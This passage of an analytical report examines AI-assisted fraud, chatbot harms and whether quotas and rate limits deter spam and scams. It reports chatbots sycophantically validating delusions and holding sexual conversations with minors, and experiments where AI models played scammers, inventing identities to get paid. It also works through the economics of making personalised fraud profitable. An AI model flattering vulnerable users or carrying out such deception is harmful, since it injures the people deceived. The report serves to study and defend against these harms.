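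The fraudsters had apparently prepared the footage in advance from public recordings, so the call involved little real conversation. The call only had to overcome the doubts that the written message had raised. The fraud took a handful of messages, some calls and 15 payments averaging about $1.7 million each. A bank would have seen those payments coming from a genuine employee with authority to make them.

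According to the Singapore police, a similar fraud in Singapore began in March 2025 when someone posing as a company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a video call with a fake chief executive. The director sent more than $499,000, then became suspicious when the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the first payment.

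An imitated voice can be enough to defraud someone. Early in 2025, fraudsters phoned wealthy Italians using what seemed to be an AI imitation of the defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Italian police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it.

These cases attracted attention because the sums were large or the victims well known, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss. The FTC's $3.5 billion total for imposter scams in 2025 doesn't help much, because it combines targeted and mass frauds, with and without AI. Victims may not know whether a voice was synthetic, and companies have good reasons to keep quiet. Arup did not confirm that it was the victim until May 2024, about three months after police described the case.

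Some targeted frauds take longer. In romance-baiting, the offender spends weeks or months on a false friendship or romance before suggesting a fake investment. Personalised phishing can be much quicker, since a single well-researched email may be enough to obtain a password. In each case one success can justify a lot of preparation, which is why offenders did this work by hand long before they had AI.

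### Chatbots that harm their users

The evidence on chatbots comes largely from lawsuits, which present one side's account. Companies have confirmed some of the underlying problems, but have usually not confirmed that their chatbots caused a particular person's injury or death.

Sexualised conversations with minors are one such problem. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to have romantic or "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine, said these passages were a mistake and removed them. The guidelines don't show how often such conversations took place.

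Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets users talk to fictional characters, in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become dependent on its chatbots over about ten months and that they had drawn him into sexual conversations. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the claims, but in May 2025 a judge allowed the case to continue. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no trial established what had caused his death.

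Other suits concern delusions. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) describes seven cases that two legal groups filed in November 2025 on behalf of teenagers and adults. The suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (too eager to agree with and flatter users) and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI replied that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

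OpenAI had already withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, within days of releasing it, and admitted that the new version had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This confirms that the model could behave this way, but not that the behaviour caused the injuries in the seven suits, some of which may involve other versions of the model.

A delusion presumably grows because the user keeps returning with a slightly stranger idea and the chatbot supports it each time. Agreeing with somebody once is rarely dangerous, and each reply may look harmless, or even kind, on its own.

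In the most prominent suicide case, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence and wrongful death. Adam had allegedly discussed his suicide plans with ChatGPT at length before he died in April 2025, Asianet Newsable reported. According to the complaint, he had started using it for schoolwork about seven months earlier and gradually came to confide in it. The family's lawyers counted 1,275 times that ChatGPT mentioned suicide.

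OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. It said in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. That count and the 1,275 mentions of suicide could both be accurate, because a message that recommends a crisis line may itself mention suicide. The number of mentions therefore doesn't show how many replies were harmful, and a single dangerous reply can do harm even if 100 others were good.

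The length of the conversation may matter a great deal. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's rules. This is one reason some people propose limiting how long users can spend with a chatbot.

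Chatbots may also play a part in harm to people other than the user. The law firm Faegre Drinker describes an official investigation into ChatGPT's role in an April 2025 shooting. OpenAI has denied responsibility and says ChatGPT gave only factual answers available from public sources.

Lawsuits don't show how common chatbot harm is, because few people who suffer it will sue. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07%, or roughly 560,000, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

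Those figures count people in distress, whether or not ChatGPT harmed them. Many were presumably suicidal or psychotic before they opened the app, and some may have got useful help. But if ChatGPT gave a dangerous answer to only one in 1,000 of the 1.2 million, 1,200 people would receive one each week.

Children use chatbots widely too. Thorn (2026) surveyed 1,000 young people aged 9 to 17 in 2025. Thorn reported separately that 67% of them had used an AI chatbot or companion. Of those who had experienced an online sexual interaction, 15% had turned to a chatbot for advice or support afterwards. So a child who is being groomed or blackmailed may tell a chatbot before telling anyone else, and a bad answer could add to the harm the abuser has already begun.

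### Few messages, lasting damage

All of these harms involve too little traffic to stand out by volume. A groomer may send a few hundred messages, and making a fake nude may take one request. A teenager who talks to a chatbot for hours every day uses it more than most people, but no more than a programmer or a novelist might.

The content may not stand out either, at least early on. Many players ask each other's age, and finance departments often handle confidential payments. Later messages may be much more explicit, but by then a groomer has often moved the child to an encrypted app. Even a reviewer who can read the whole conversation has to recognise the danger in time to act.

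Stopping the next contact also doesn't undo the damage already done. Banks and police can sometimes recover money, as they did in Singapore, if the victim realises what has happened quickly enough. Images are harder to recover because anyone who has seen one may have kept a copy. Companies take 2.6 days on average to remove abuse images or videos after NCMEC asks them to. Pictures of one abused child have circulated for 20 years and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files NCMEC receives, or about 190 times a day.

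Volume still affects the total harm, because many offenders look for more than one victim. WeProtect Global Alliance cites a study of a popular livestreaming platform between October 2020 and August 2022, which found that hundreds of accounts had targeted more than 270,000 children, trying to manipulate them into producing sexual images. Even if there were nearly 1,000 accounts, each would have targeted about 270 children on average. A limit of ten children per account would have kept the number of children reached below 10,000, unless the offenders had opened new accounts.

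## Has AI made targeted fraud as cheap to repeat as spam?

Deceiving a particular person used to take hours of human work, which limited how many people fraudsters could target. AI can now research a stranger, write them a personal email and hold a short conversation for a few cents. That is far more than a spam email costs, but cheap enough to make many more people worth targeting. Fraudsters still rely mostly on people to get large sums out of victims, and they need accounts and ways to move the money.

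### Why effort protects most people

Plenty of people would fall for a well-researched scam, but few ever receive one. Herley's explanation is that an attack that takes effort on each target is profitable only when the fraudster picks the right targets, who are hard to identify from the outside.

Suppose an attempt costs C on average and a success yields G. To avoid losing money, the attacker needs at least a fraction T = C/G of attempts to succeed. Let d be the fraction of people who are "viable" targets, meaning they would fall for the attack and the attacker could get money from them. If d is at least T, the attacker can target people at random without losing money. If not, the attacker has to look for signs of viability, such as occupation or postcode, and attack only the people who show them.

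To raise the odds that a target is viable from roughly d to T, the attacker needs signs that are about T/d times as common among viable people as among everyone else. Under Bayes' theorem, the odds of being viable among people who show the signs are the original odds multiplied by that ratio. The approximation works when d and T are both small.

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and each success brings in $600. If an attempt costs $30, one in 20 must succeed for the attacker to break even, so T/d is 500. The attacker therefore needs signs that are 500 times as common among viable people as among others. If an attempt costs three cents, only one in 20,000 must succeed, and T/d falls to 0.5. The attacker then needs no signs, because a random attempt brings in six cents on average and costs three.

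Signs that are 500 times as common among victims as among other people are very hard to find. Herley compares the problem with medical testing. A mammogram detects about 94% of cancers and wrongly flags about 6.5% of healthy patients, so a positive result is roughly 14.5 times as common among people with cancer as among people without it. Doctors had decades of research and millions of examples to help them reach that accuracy. In the illustration, a fraudster with an equally good test could afford to spend only about 87 cents per attempt.

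Fraudsters who demand stronger signs that someone is a viable target also miss more of the people they could have cheated. In one of Herley's examples, one person in 100,000 is viable and one attempt in ten has to succeed. With his classifier, the attacker would pursue fewer than 1% of the viable people. The rest are just as vulnerable, but attackers can't find them cheaply enough. Attackers also need a large collection of victims before they can learn to recognize new ones.

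All of this protection depends on an attempt costing more than d × G, which is six cents in the illustration. That cost, C, has to include everything Herley counts: finding victims, the attack itself, and turning access into money.

### Personalised emails for a few cents

Two experiments measured how cheaply AI can do spear phishing, which means writing a phishing email for a particular recipient.

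In *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. An AI tool used each person's affiliation and field of work to search the web and compile a profile, which was accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, then wrote an email based on the profile. Other participants got an ordinary spam-like email, an email by human experts, or an AI email that a person had checked and sometimes edited.

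In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues ran a much bigger test on 7,741 staff at a German university. Their software searched for each email address, read the first five results, wrote a profile, picked a plausible sender from a list and composed the message. It used only small open-weight models running on the researchers' own hardware. For comparison, a senior researcher wrote 100 personalised emails by hand, with five minutes for research and two for writing. Everyone else got one of two generic emails.

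| | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a generic email | 12% | 3.7% (AI-written), 4.1% (human-written) |
| Clicked on an AI-personalised email | 54% | 10.0% |
| Clicked on an email by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |
| Cost of an AI-personalised email | About 4 cents | Under 3 cents |
| Time to do the same work by hand | About 34 minutes | 7 minutes |

Studies disagree about whether AI writes phishing emails as effectively as people do. Heiding and colleagues found that AI did as well as human experts, but each of their groups had only about 25 members, so the AI's true click rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 71%. The experts had also written for a wide range of research interests and hadn't researched each recipient. A formatting error expanded the link in 11 of the 24 expert emails, which for unclear reasons raised their click rate to 72%.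 The rate for the other 13 works out at about 38%.

The human clearly did better in the larger study, but Czybik and colleagues used weaker models, and in a small side trial ChatGPT wrote better profiles. The university had warned staff that a phishing exercise was coming and had run similar exercises before, which probably lowered overall click rates. But the researchers had also set the spam filter to let their emails through. This may not have mattered much, since the filter caught only one of 3,949 emails when they tested it.

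Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but this probably overstates its effect. Only staff with information about them online could get a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to staff without any. Among staff who did have information online, 5.9% of those who received a generic email clicked (32 of 547), compared with a click rate of 10.4% for AI-personalised emails (330 of 3,177 delivered). Personalisation therefore multiplied the click rate by about 1.8.

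More personal information didn't make the AI's messages more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked 6.3% of the time, compared with more than 12% for everyone else. Czybik and colleagues found that the models tended to paraphrase long profiles and drift away from the specific facts. People with a large public presence may also be warier.

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails with four levels of personal detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague's name and a shared project. With each extra level, the odds that someone would say they'd click rose by 28%, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But details that were wrong, vague or out of keeping with how the workplace communicates made people suspicious, which is another reason extra detail can backfire. The participants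 knew the emails were fake, so their answers are a poor guide to how often people click in a real inbox.

AI is already the cheaper way to get clicks, even though the human's emails worked much better. At Czybik and colleagues' rates, a click costs about 30 cents with AI. Seven minutes of human work costs 26 cents at $2.25 an hour, the world average wage that Heiding and colleagues use, which comes to about $1.08 per click.

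Bulk spam costs $100 to $500 per million emails, as mentioned earlier, so an AI-personalised email costs 60 to 300 times as much. Doubling the recipients also doubles the computing bill, so the attack isn't strictly scalable in Herley's sense. But the bill is so small that it hardly limits anyone. Czybik and colleagues spent about $120 on computing and searches for 4,010 people.

### A click is not a loss

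Somebody who clicks on a phishing link may close the page at once. To lose money, they usually have to enter a password or make a payment, and then the fraudster has to get the money before a bank stops it. Neither experiment measured any of this.

Heiding and colleagues assumed that a successful attack yields $136. They also assumed that clicks lead to payoffs as often as visits lead to purchases in ordinary online marketing, where the rate ranges from 0.6% to 7.9%, with a median of 2.35%. These rates aren't absurd, since Kanich and colleagues found a similar range for pharmacy and free-program spam. But they may not apply to fraud, because buying pills is a different decision from handing over a bank password.

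They also estimated that building the tool would take 260 hours and cost about $16,000. At the median conversion rate, the profits from about 9,900 emails would cover that cost.

That result depends heavily on the 54% click rate. With the 10% that Czybik and colleagues found, the break-even point rises to about 69,000 emails. At the lowest conversion rate, an email would bring in about eight cents and cost about nine, including a minute of the fraudster's time, so the fraudster would never break even. Heiding and colleagues also left out the time it takes to turn a click into money, which they acknowledge probably makes phishing look too profitable. But today's coding agents could presumably build the tool for much less than $16,000.

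So AI spear phishing is probably profitable for a competent gang with a long list of targets. Heiding and colleagues' further claim that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable is much shakier.

### Can AI hold the conversation?

Many frauds rely on conversations, whose main cost has been human labour. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) tested whether current AI models would carry out these conversations. In the scam tested, a seller offers free patio furniture, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models each played the seller in 120 conversations. The same models played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

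Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 ended with the buyer paying at least part of the fee, usually by the third or fourth turn. The experiment cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that rate, a fraudster who collected $35 (half the fee) from each victim would cover the cost of the conversations if one buyer in 2,300 paid. If a person earning $2.25 an hour spent ten minutes on each conversation instead, about one buyer in 93 would have to pay for the fraudster to break even on those costs.

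The success rate is weak evidence of how real buyers would behave, because Squire designed the simulated buyers to be persuadable and their instructions mentioned a simulation. The guarded buyers, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real, traceable person, paid in only 21% of the conversations where the model went along with the scam. Some sellers convinced them by inventing an identity. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, gave a guarded buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and got paid in all 16.

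Some models didn't cooperate with the fraud. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery. But fraudsters can choose their model, and eight of the ten played the seller in nearly every conversation, so the cost figure is more useful than the success rate. However, that figure covers only the conversation, not the marketplace account or moving the money.

A romance-baiting scam takes far more conversation. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) describe three stages in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*: the scammer contacts many people and picks promising targets (the "hook"), builds their trust (the "line") and gets them to invest (the "sinker").

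The researchers tested whether AI could carry out the middle stage. They recruited volunteers, mostly from a university community, to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, and 22 finished. The participants believed both partners were human, but one was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

Each morning, the agent's software gave the model a persona, an agenda for the day, summaries of the previous days and the last 20 messages. It made the replies look more human by splitting them into short bursts, adding typos and waiting before sending. If a participant went quiet, the software decided whether a friendly check-in would seem natural. The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted its excuse that it was forgetful.

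On the last day, both partners asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported trusting the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One participant described talking to it as almost addictive.

Six people is a small difference, and the two requests weren't identical. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app. Two days earlier, the AI's persona had talked about helping a friend improve that app, which gave it a ready-made reason for the request. The human partners also had only six hours' training and little at stake, whereas real scammers may have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. Installing a free app is also a much smaller risk than investing your savings.

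Participants also had to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial doesn't show whether an AI could keep a stranger interested. The trial's seven-day length is a smaller problem than it seems, because a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar describes having just four days for each victim (Kinetz, 2026, *Four days to make victims fall in love*). The trial is decent evidence that an AI can keep up a convincing friendship for a week, but weak evidence that AI is better at this than a professional scammer.

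### Why scam compounds still use people

If AI can do this work, it could replace most of the people in a scam compound. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the others included managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% (roughly 260 people) worked on the hook and line stages, largely by following scripts. Other divisions may be organised differently, so this figure may not be typical of the industry.

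All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI from late 2024 onwards said that they or their colleagues used ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to suggest replies to victims, translate messages and polish their own drafts. Some groups were testing whether one worker could use AI to answer several victims at once, but nobody described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage, let alone the whole scam.

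Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI. Squire's conversations cost 1.5 cents each, or very roughly a quarter of a cent per message, but a romance scam involves thousands of messages and a lot of memory. At Squire's rate per message, for example, 50 replies a day for 60 days would cost $7.50, or $75 if long chat histories and extra checks made each reply ten times as expensive. A coerced worker who costs the compound $300 a month and handles 30 victims at a time would cost $20 per victim over the same period.

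With those invented figures, either option could be cheaper. So the insiders may well have been right in 2025, but falling AI prices could change the answer even without a technical breakthrough. The people who run compounds also have reasons to switch besides the price of a message. For example, police can raid a building of 300 people much more easily than they can find a gang that rents computers.

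It's hard to tell how far the switch has gone since. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to an operation in Poipet, Cambodia, which used ChatGPT for romance and investment fraud. That confirms scammers still use AI, but not that it works without human help. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) analysed mobile messaging scams using data from Reddit, but the researchers couldn't tell which messages AI had written.

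Cheap conversation also helps fraudsters choose their victims. In the compounds, workers had to find out a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few chats, and the team then decided whether to continue. In Herley's terms, they were collecting signs of viability. Workers had to question everyone who replied, including people who turned out to be poor or suspicious. If an AI can ask the same questions for a cent or two, the gang can screen far more people and save its staff for the best prospects.

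Defenders can use the same technology to keep scammers busy with fake victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) describes AI agents that pose as victims or accomplices to gather intelligence, and predicts that scammers will automate the detection of such agents. Wasting a scammer's time does less damage when the scammer is a program, so the intelligence may prove more valuable than the delay.

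### What still costs money for every victim

AI has made researching a stranger, writing to them and holding a short chat cheap enough to repeat on a huge scale. Keeping up a false romance for weeks is probably close to being cheap enough too. But large thefts still need skilled people for the final steps, and every fraud needs some way to collect the money.

The insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed consistently said that senior staff took over for the sinker stage. In this stage, the scammers show the victim fake profits and often allow a few real withdrawals, then press for larger investments. When the victim tries to take the money out, they invent fees or freeze the account. A clumsy reply at this point could waste weeks of work.

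Paying a skilled person makes sense when a victim may lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, because a small improvement in the odds of success is worth far more than the wages. It doesn't make sense for a $70 delivery fee, and in Squire's simulations the AI handled everything up to the payment. Small frauds will therefore probably become fully automatic first. Large ones may keep a human at the end even after AI can do most of the job.

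The need to move stolen money also limits fraud. Banks can reverse many fraudulent transfers, so criminals recruit "money mules", who receive the money and send it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley points out that a mule is useful only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. He concludes that the supply of mules, not the supply of stolen passwords, limits fraud that relies on those passwords. Romance-baiting gangs partly avoid this problem by getting victims to send cryptocurrency themselves, but the gangs still have to launder it.

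Accounts cost money too. Gressel and colleagues found that gangs often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a dating or social media profile. A fake investment website could cost less per target, because a gang could show the same site to any number of people. One trafficking victim had heard that a copy cost a little over $200.

The earlier illustration counted only the three-cent cost of each message. This one adds the later steps, again with mostly invented figures. Suppose a gang sends personalised messages to a million people, and 10,000 reply. One hundred of them lose $600 each, and the gang spends $200 per victim to extract and launder the money.

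| | People hold the conversations | AI holds the conversations |
|---|---|---|
| One million messages at 3 cents | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| 10,000 conversations | $50,000 (at $5 each) | $150 (at 1.5 cents each) |
| Extracting and laundering the money | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $50,150 |
| Money taken from victims | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Result | $40,000 loss | $9,850 profit |

Automating the conversations makes the fraud profitable. The personalised messages are now the largest cost, and they may not be worth the money. If the gang sent generic messages at 0.05 cents each and found 56 victims instead of 100, in line with the 1.8-fold difference in clicks, it would make about $21,800. Personalising the first message is more profitable only if each victim loses more than about $870. This may be one reason romance-baiting gangs can still open with a mass "wrong number" text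 and give personal attention only to people who reply.

Each victim still costs the gang $200 at the end, however cheap the conversation becomes. If banks and police could raise that cost to $300, the AI version of the personalised campaign would lose $150.

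## What do quotas and rate limits prevent?

A quota can stop a money-making scheme even if some messages get through, as long as each account earns less than it cost. The break-even quota is the number of contacts an account must make to cover that cost.

Suppose an account costs a and makes q contacts over its lifetime. Each contact costs c and has a probability p of bringing in a gain of g. The expected profit from the account is

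q(pg − c) − a.

Setting this to zero gives the break-even quota:

q* = a / (pg − c).

If a platform holds accounts below q*, the offender loses money on the average account, and buying more accounts only makes the loss bigger. Above q*, each account makes a profit, so the offender can get around the cap by buying more of them. (If pg is smaller than c, the scheme loses money at any volume.)

The table works this out for two invented schemes.

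| | Mass spam | Targeted fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an account (a) | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Cost of a contact (c) | $0.0001 | $0.03 |
| Chance of success (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Gain from a success (g) | $50 | $2,000 |
| Expected profit per contact (pg − c) | $0.0004 | $3.97 |
| Break-even quota (q*) | 250 | 0.025 |

A cap of 100 contacts per account stops the spam by making it unprofitable. Each account would cost ten cents and earn four, so a spammer who wanted to reach a million people would spend $1,000 on accounts to earn $400.

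No usable cap would stop the fraud. Even if each account could contact only one person, the fraudster could buy 500 accounts and send 500 messages for $65, and would expect to take $2,000 from one victim. A cap of 100 people per account would make the fraud unprofitable only if each account cost more than $397, well above the $70 to $100 that scam gangs have paid for the identity documents behind a profile.

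Platforms seldom know p or g, and the break-even quota is sensitive to both. If the spammer's success rate rose to three in 100,000, that quota would fall from 250 to about 71, so a cap of 100 would no longer be strict enough.

The formula also counts contacts over an account's whole life, while most limits apply per hour or per day. A spammer who can contact 100 people a day passes 250 contacts on the third day. A rate limit therefore makes this kind of spam unprofitable only if the platform also closes the account quickly.

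Some offenders don't need to make a profit. A government can pay for propaganda indefinitely, and a groomer isn't after money. A cap can still limit how many people they reach, but only if they have trouble getting more accounts.

### Charging for email with computing time

A cap also has to be high enough for honest users. Researchers studied this problem for email more than 20 years ago, when they considered whether to make senders pay for each message.

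In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time on each email instead of paying a fee. In a later version called hashcash, the sender's computer has to find a string of characters whose hash (a scrambled fingerprint of the data) begins with a certain number of zeros. It can find one only by trial and error, but the recipient's computer can check it almost instantly. The string includes the recipient's address and the time, so a spammer can't reuse it for someone else. If finding each string takes 43.2 seconds, a computer can send at most 2,000 emails a day.

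Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, calculated how hard the puzzles would have to be. They estimated that a spammer's computer cost about $1 a day to run, and that a spammer with 100 computers would want $1 a day in profit from each. At the going rate of 0.005 cents per email, each computer would need to send 40,000 emails a day.

But if spam became scarcer, its price would probably rise. Spammers had once charged as much as 0.1 cents per email. At that price, if about three emails in 100,000 led to a sale, an advertiser would spend $33 per sale. Someone selling mortgage leads could afford that, since each lead was worth about $50. At 0.1 cents per email, a computer could earn its $2 with only 2,000 emails, so the limit could be no higher than that.

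The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, well below a limit of 2,000. But spammers would buy fast computers, and the fastest machines were about four times as quick as the slowest, even on puzzles designed to reduce the advantage of speed. A puzzle that held a spammer to 2,000 emails a day might therefore hold an honest person with an old computer to about 500.

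Spammers could also hijack other people's computers and pay nothing for the processing time. Laurie and Clayton assumed that spammers controlled a million such machines. Keeping spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 emails a day, so each email would have to take nearly six minutes of computing.

The researchers then looked at one day's email from about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The looser limit would have blocked at least some email from 0.62% of them (roughly 310 people), and the stricter one from 1.56% (roughly 780). Some of these customers ran mailing lists and might have qualified for an exemption.

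Hourly limits did much worse, affecting between 5% and 13% of customers. Many people switched on their computers and sent all their email at once, while a spammer's machine could send email all night.

Putting the same burden on every message works only if spammers need to send far more than almost any honest person does. Laurie and Clayton hoped for a gap of many orders of magnitude, but found that their limits were only four to eight times the average honest user's volume. They concluded that the scheme was not viable.

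One response is to require more computation from some senders than from others. *Proof of Work can Work*, a 2006 paper by Debin Liu and Jean Camp discussed in CircleID's *Another Try at Proof-of-Work e-Postage Email*, took this approach. It would spare honest people who send a lot of email, if the system could recognise them. Hijacked computers remain a problem, because spammers can use them to do the computation without paying for it and may benefit from their owners' good reputations.

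### Recent limits on email

Laurie and Clayton's numbers are old, but Microsoft recently ran into the same difficulty. *Exchange Online to introduce External Recipient Rate Limit* (2024) announced that each mailbox on Microsoft's hosted business email service would be limited to 2,000 recipients outside the organisation in any 24 hours, which happens to be the number Laurie and Clayton had reached.

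Microsoft planned to introduce the cap in January 2025, then postponed it to April 2026 after customers objected. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Cancels Exchange Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026), the objections seem to have grown as organisations worked out how the cap would affect them.

In January 2026, Microsoft canceled its planned cap on how many external recipients a mailbox could email. The company's *Exchange Online canceling the Mailbox External Recipient Rate Limit* (2026) explains that the cap would have caused customers significant operational problems, especially because the available services for sending bulk email were limited. Since the cap never took effect, nobody knows how much spam it would have prevented.

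Google took a different approach with Gmail, where a business can still send a million emails a day if it follows the rules for bulk senders. Since February 2024, anyone who sends at least 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate their email, avoid unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe, according to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*. Google began enforcing these rules more strictly in November 2025, and it may delay or reject messages that break them.

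Authentication shows that an email really comes from the domain in its sender address. Without it, spammers can send under other people's names, so it's hard to count how much any one sender has sent. Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, which announced the rules for bulk senders, reported that an earlier authentication requirement had cut the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received by 75%.

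The newer rules also seem to have had a large effect. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion, according to Google figures cited in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* by Valimail, which sells email authentication.

These figures measure compliance rather than harm. Some of the missing messages were probably spam, but others came from careless businesses that have since fixed their settings. Fraudsters can also register their own domains and authenticate their email. A spammer who sends fewer than 5,000 messages from each of many domains may avoid the bulk-sender rules.

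### Caps on unwanted messages and replies

A messaging service can burden honest users less by capping only the messages that nobody answers. MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025) describes WhatsApp's test of a monthly limit on messages to unknown people who haven't responded. WhatsApp planned to try different limits in several countries and to warn users who were close to theirs.

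WhatsApp didn't disclose its limit on messages sent without replies. According to 9to5Mac's *WhatsApp to restrict how many messages users can send without replies*, three messages to someone you met at a conference would all count towards the limit unless the person answered.

A limit on unanswered messages restricts a sender more when fewer people reply. If a fraction r of first messages get a reply and the limit is Q unanswered messages, a sender can contact about Q / (1 − r) people. With a limit of 100, someone who gets replies from 90% of new contacts could message 1,000 people, while a spammer who gets replies from 0.1% could message only about 100.

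This widens the gap that Laurie and Clayton found too narrow. It would still hurt some honest senders, such as a clinic whose patients don't answer appointment reminders, and it would do nothing about a groomer or a romance scammer whose target is already replying.

In July 2023, X (formerly Twitter) capped the number of direct messages that unverified accounts could send each day. Fortune (2023) reported that the company had recently seen spam fall 70% in a week, but that was after it let users choose to accept messages only from verified accounts and people they followed. The fall is therefore not evidence that the cap reduced spam.

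Since February 2026, X has let software reply to a post through its official developer interface only if the post's author has mentioned the software's account or quoted one of its posts, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). Spammers had been using automated accounts to reply to popular posts within seconds.

In May, X cut its posting quotas for non-paying users. Social Media Today reported that they could previously post 2,400 times a day and can now make 50 original posts and 200 replies. They can still send 500 direct messages a day.

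These limits didn't end the problem. In July, X removed 42,000 accounts that were using chatbots to write replies, according to Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time*. At 200 replies each, that many accounts could post 8.4 million replies a day without breaking the new quota.

Most were posting about AI to build an audience, hoping technology companies would then pay them for promotion. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that one spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months.

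There might have been even more spam without the quotas. X changed several things within a few months and published no comparison, so the effect of each change is unknown. But the case fits the formula. A quota of 200 replies won't deter a spammer if accounts are cheap and each one earns back its cost within a few days.

### WhatsApp's forwarding limits

WhatsApp has also tried to slow the spread of rumours by limiting how many chats a user can forward a message to at once.

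An early version of WhatsApp let users forward a message to 256 chats. WhatsApp's *More changes to forwarding* describes a trial, begun in 2018, that limited forwarding to five chats in India and 20 elsewhere. WhatsApp extended the five-chat limit worldwide in January 2019, as Meyer (2019) reported in *WhatsApp Tackling Fake News by Limiting Your Ability to Forward Messages*. Since April 2020, users have been limited to one chat at a time when they forward a message that has already been forwarded many times.

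These are limits on a single action, not quotas. Someone who wants to send a rumour to 20 chats can repeat the action, but it takes more effort.

WhatsApp reported that total forwarding fell by 25% worldwide after it introduced the earlier limits. After the one-chat rule, it reported that the number of highly forwarded messages fell by 70% within about two weeks, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020).

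The 70% fall is close to what the rule would cause automatically, since someone who used to forward a message to five chats and now stops at one forwards 80% less. But WhatsApp had no control group, and forwarding had risen sharply in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, so some of the fall may have been a return to normal. Neither figure shows how many people stopped seeing false or dangerous messages.

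Melo, Vieira and colleagues (2019), in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, tested the forwarding limits in a simulation. They collected data around elections from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, and treated two groups as connected if they shared a member. The Indian network was by far the largest, with 5,839 groups and about 363,000 users.

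The researchers then modelled the spread of a message as if it were a disease. Users became "exposed" when the message reached one of their groups, and "infected" when they forwarded it. In the simulation, the researchers compared forwarding limits of five, 20 and 256 groups.

Stricter limits delayed the spread but didn't stop a highly viral message from reaching the whole network. Melo and colleagues report a delay of about tenfold in their main results, but in their conclusion they report up to a hundredfold for low limits such as five, compared with the original limit of 256.

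Limits don't block a message in the basic model partly because nobody in it ever loses interest, so a message can keep spreading until it has reached everyone. The researchers also tried a version in which messages expired, and a message that lasted 100 steps still reached more than half of the users in each country. But they ran this version only with the five-group limit, so it doesn't show how many more people that limit would protect than a looser one.

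A delay can still help, because 80% of the images in the data circulated for no more than two days. If a rumour would normally reach half the network in six hours, a tenfold delay would stretch that to 60 hours, and many people would have lost interest by then. But a delay may not be enough for the most viral messages. When the researchers used realistic gaps between posts, a message reached 60% of the Indian users within 200 minutes, even with the five-group limit.

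### Why a limit of one chat doesn't stop a rumour

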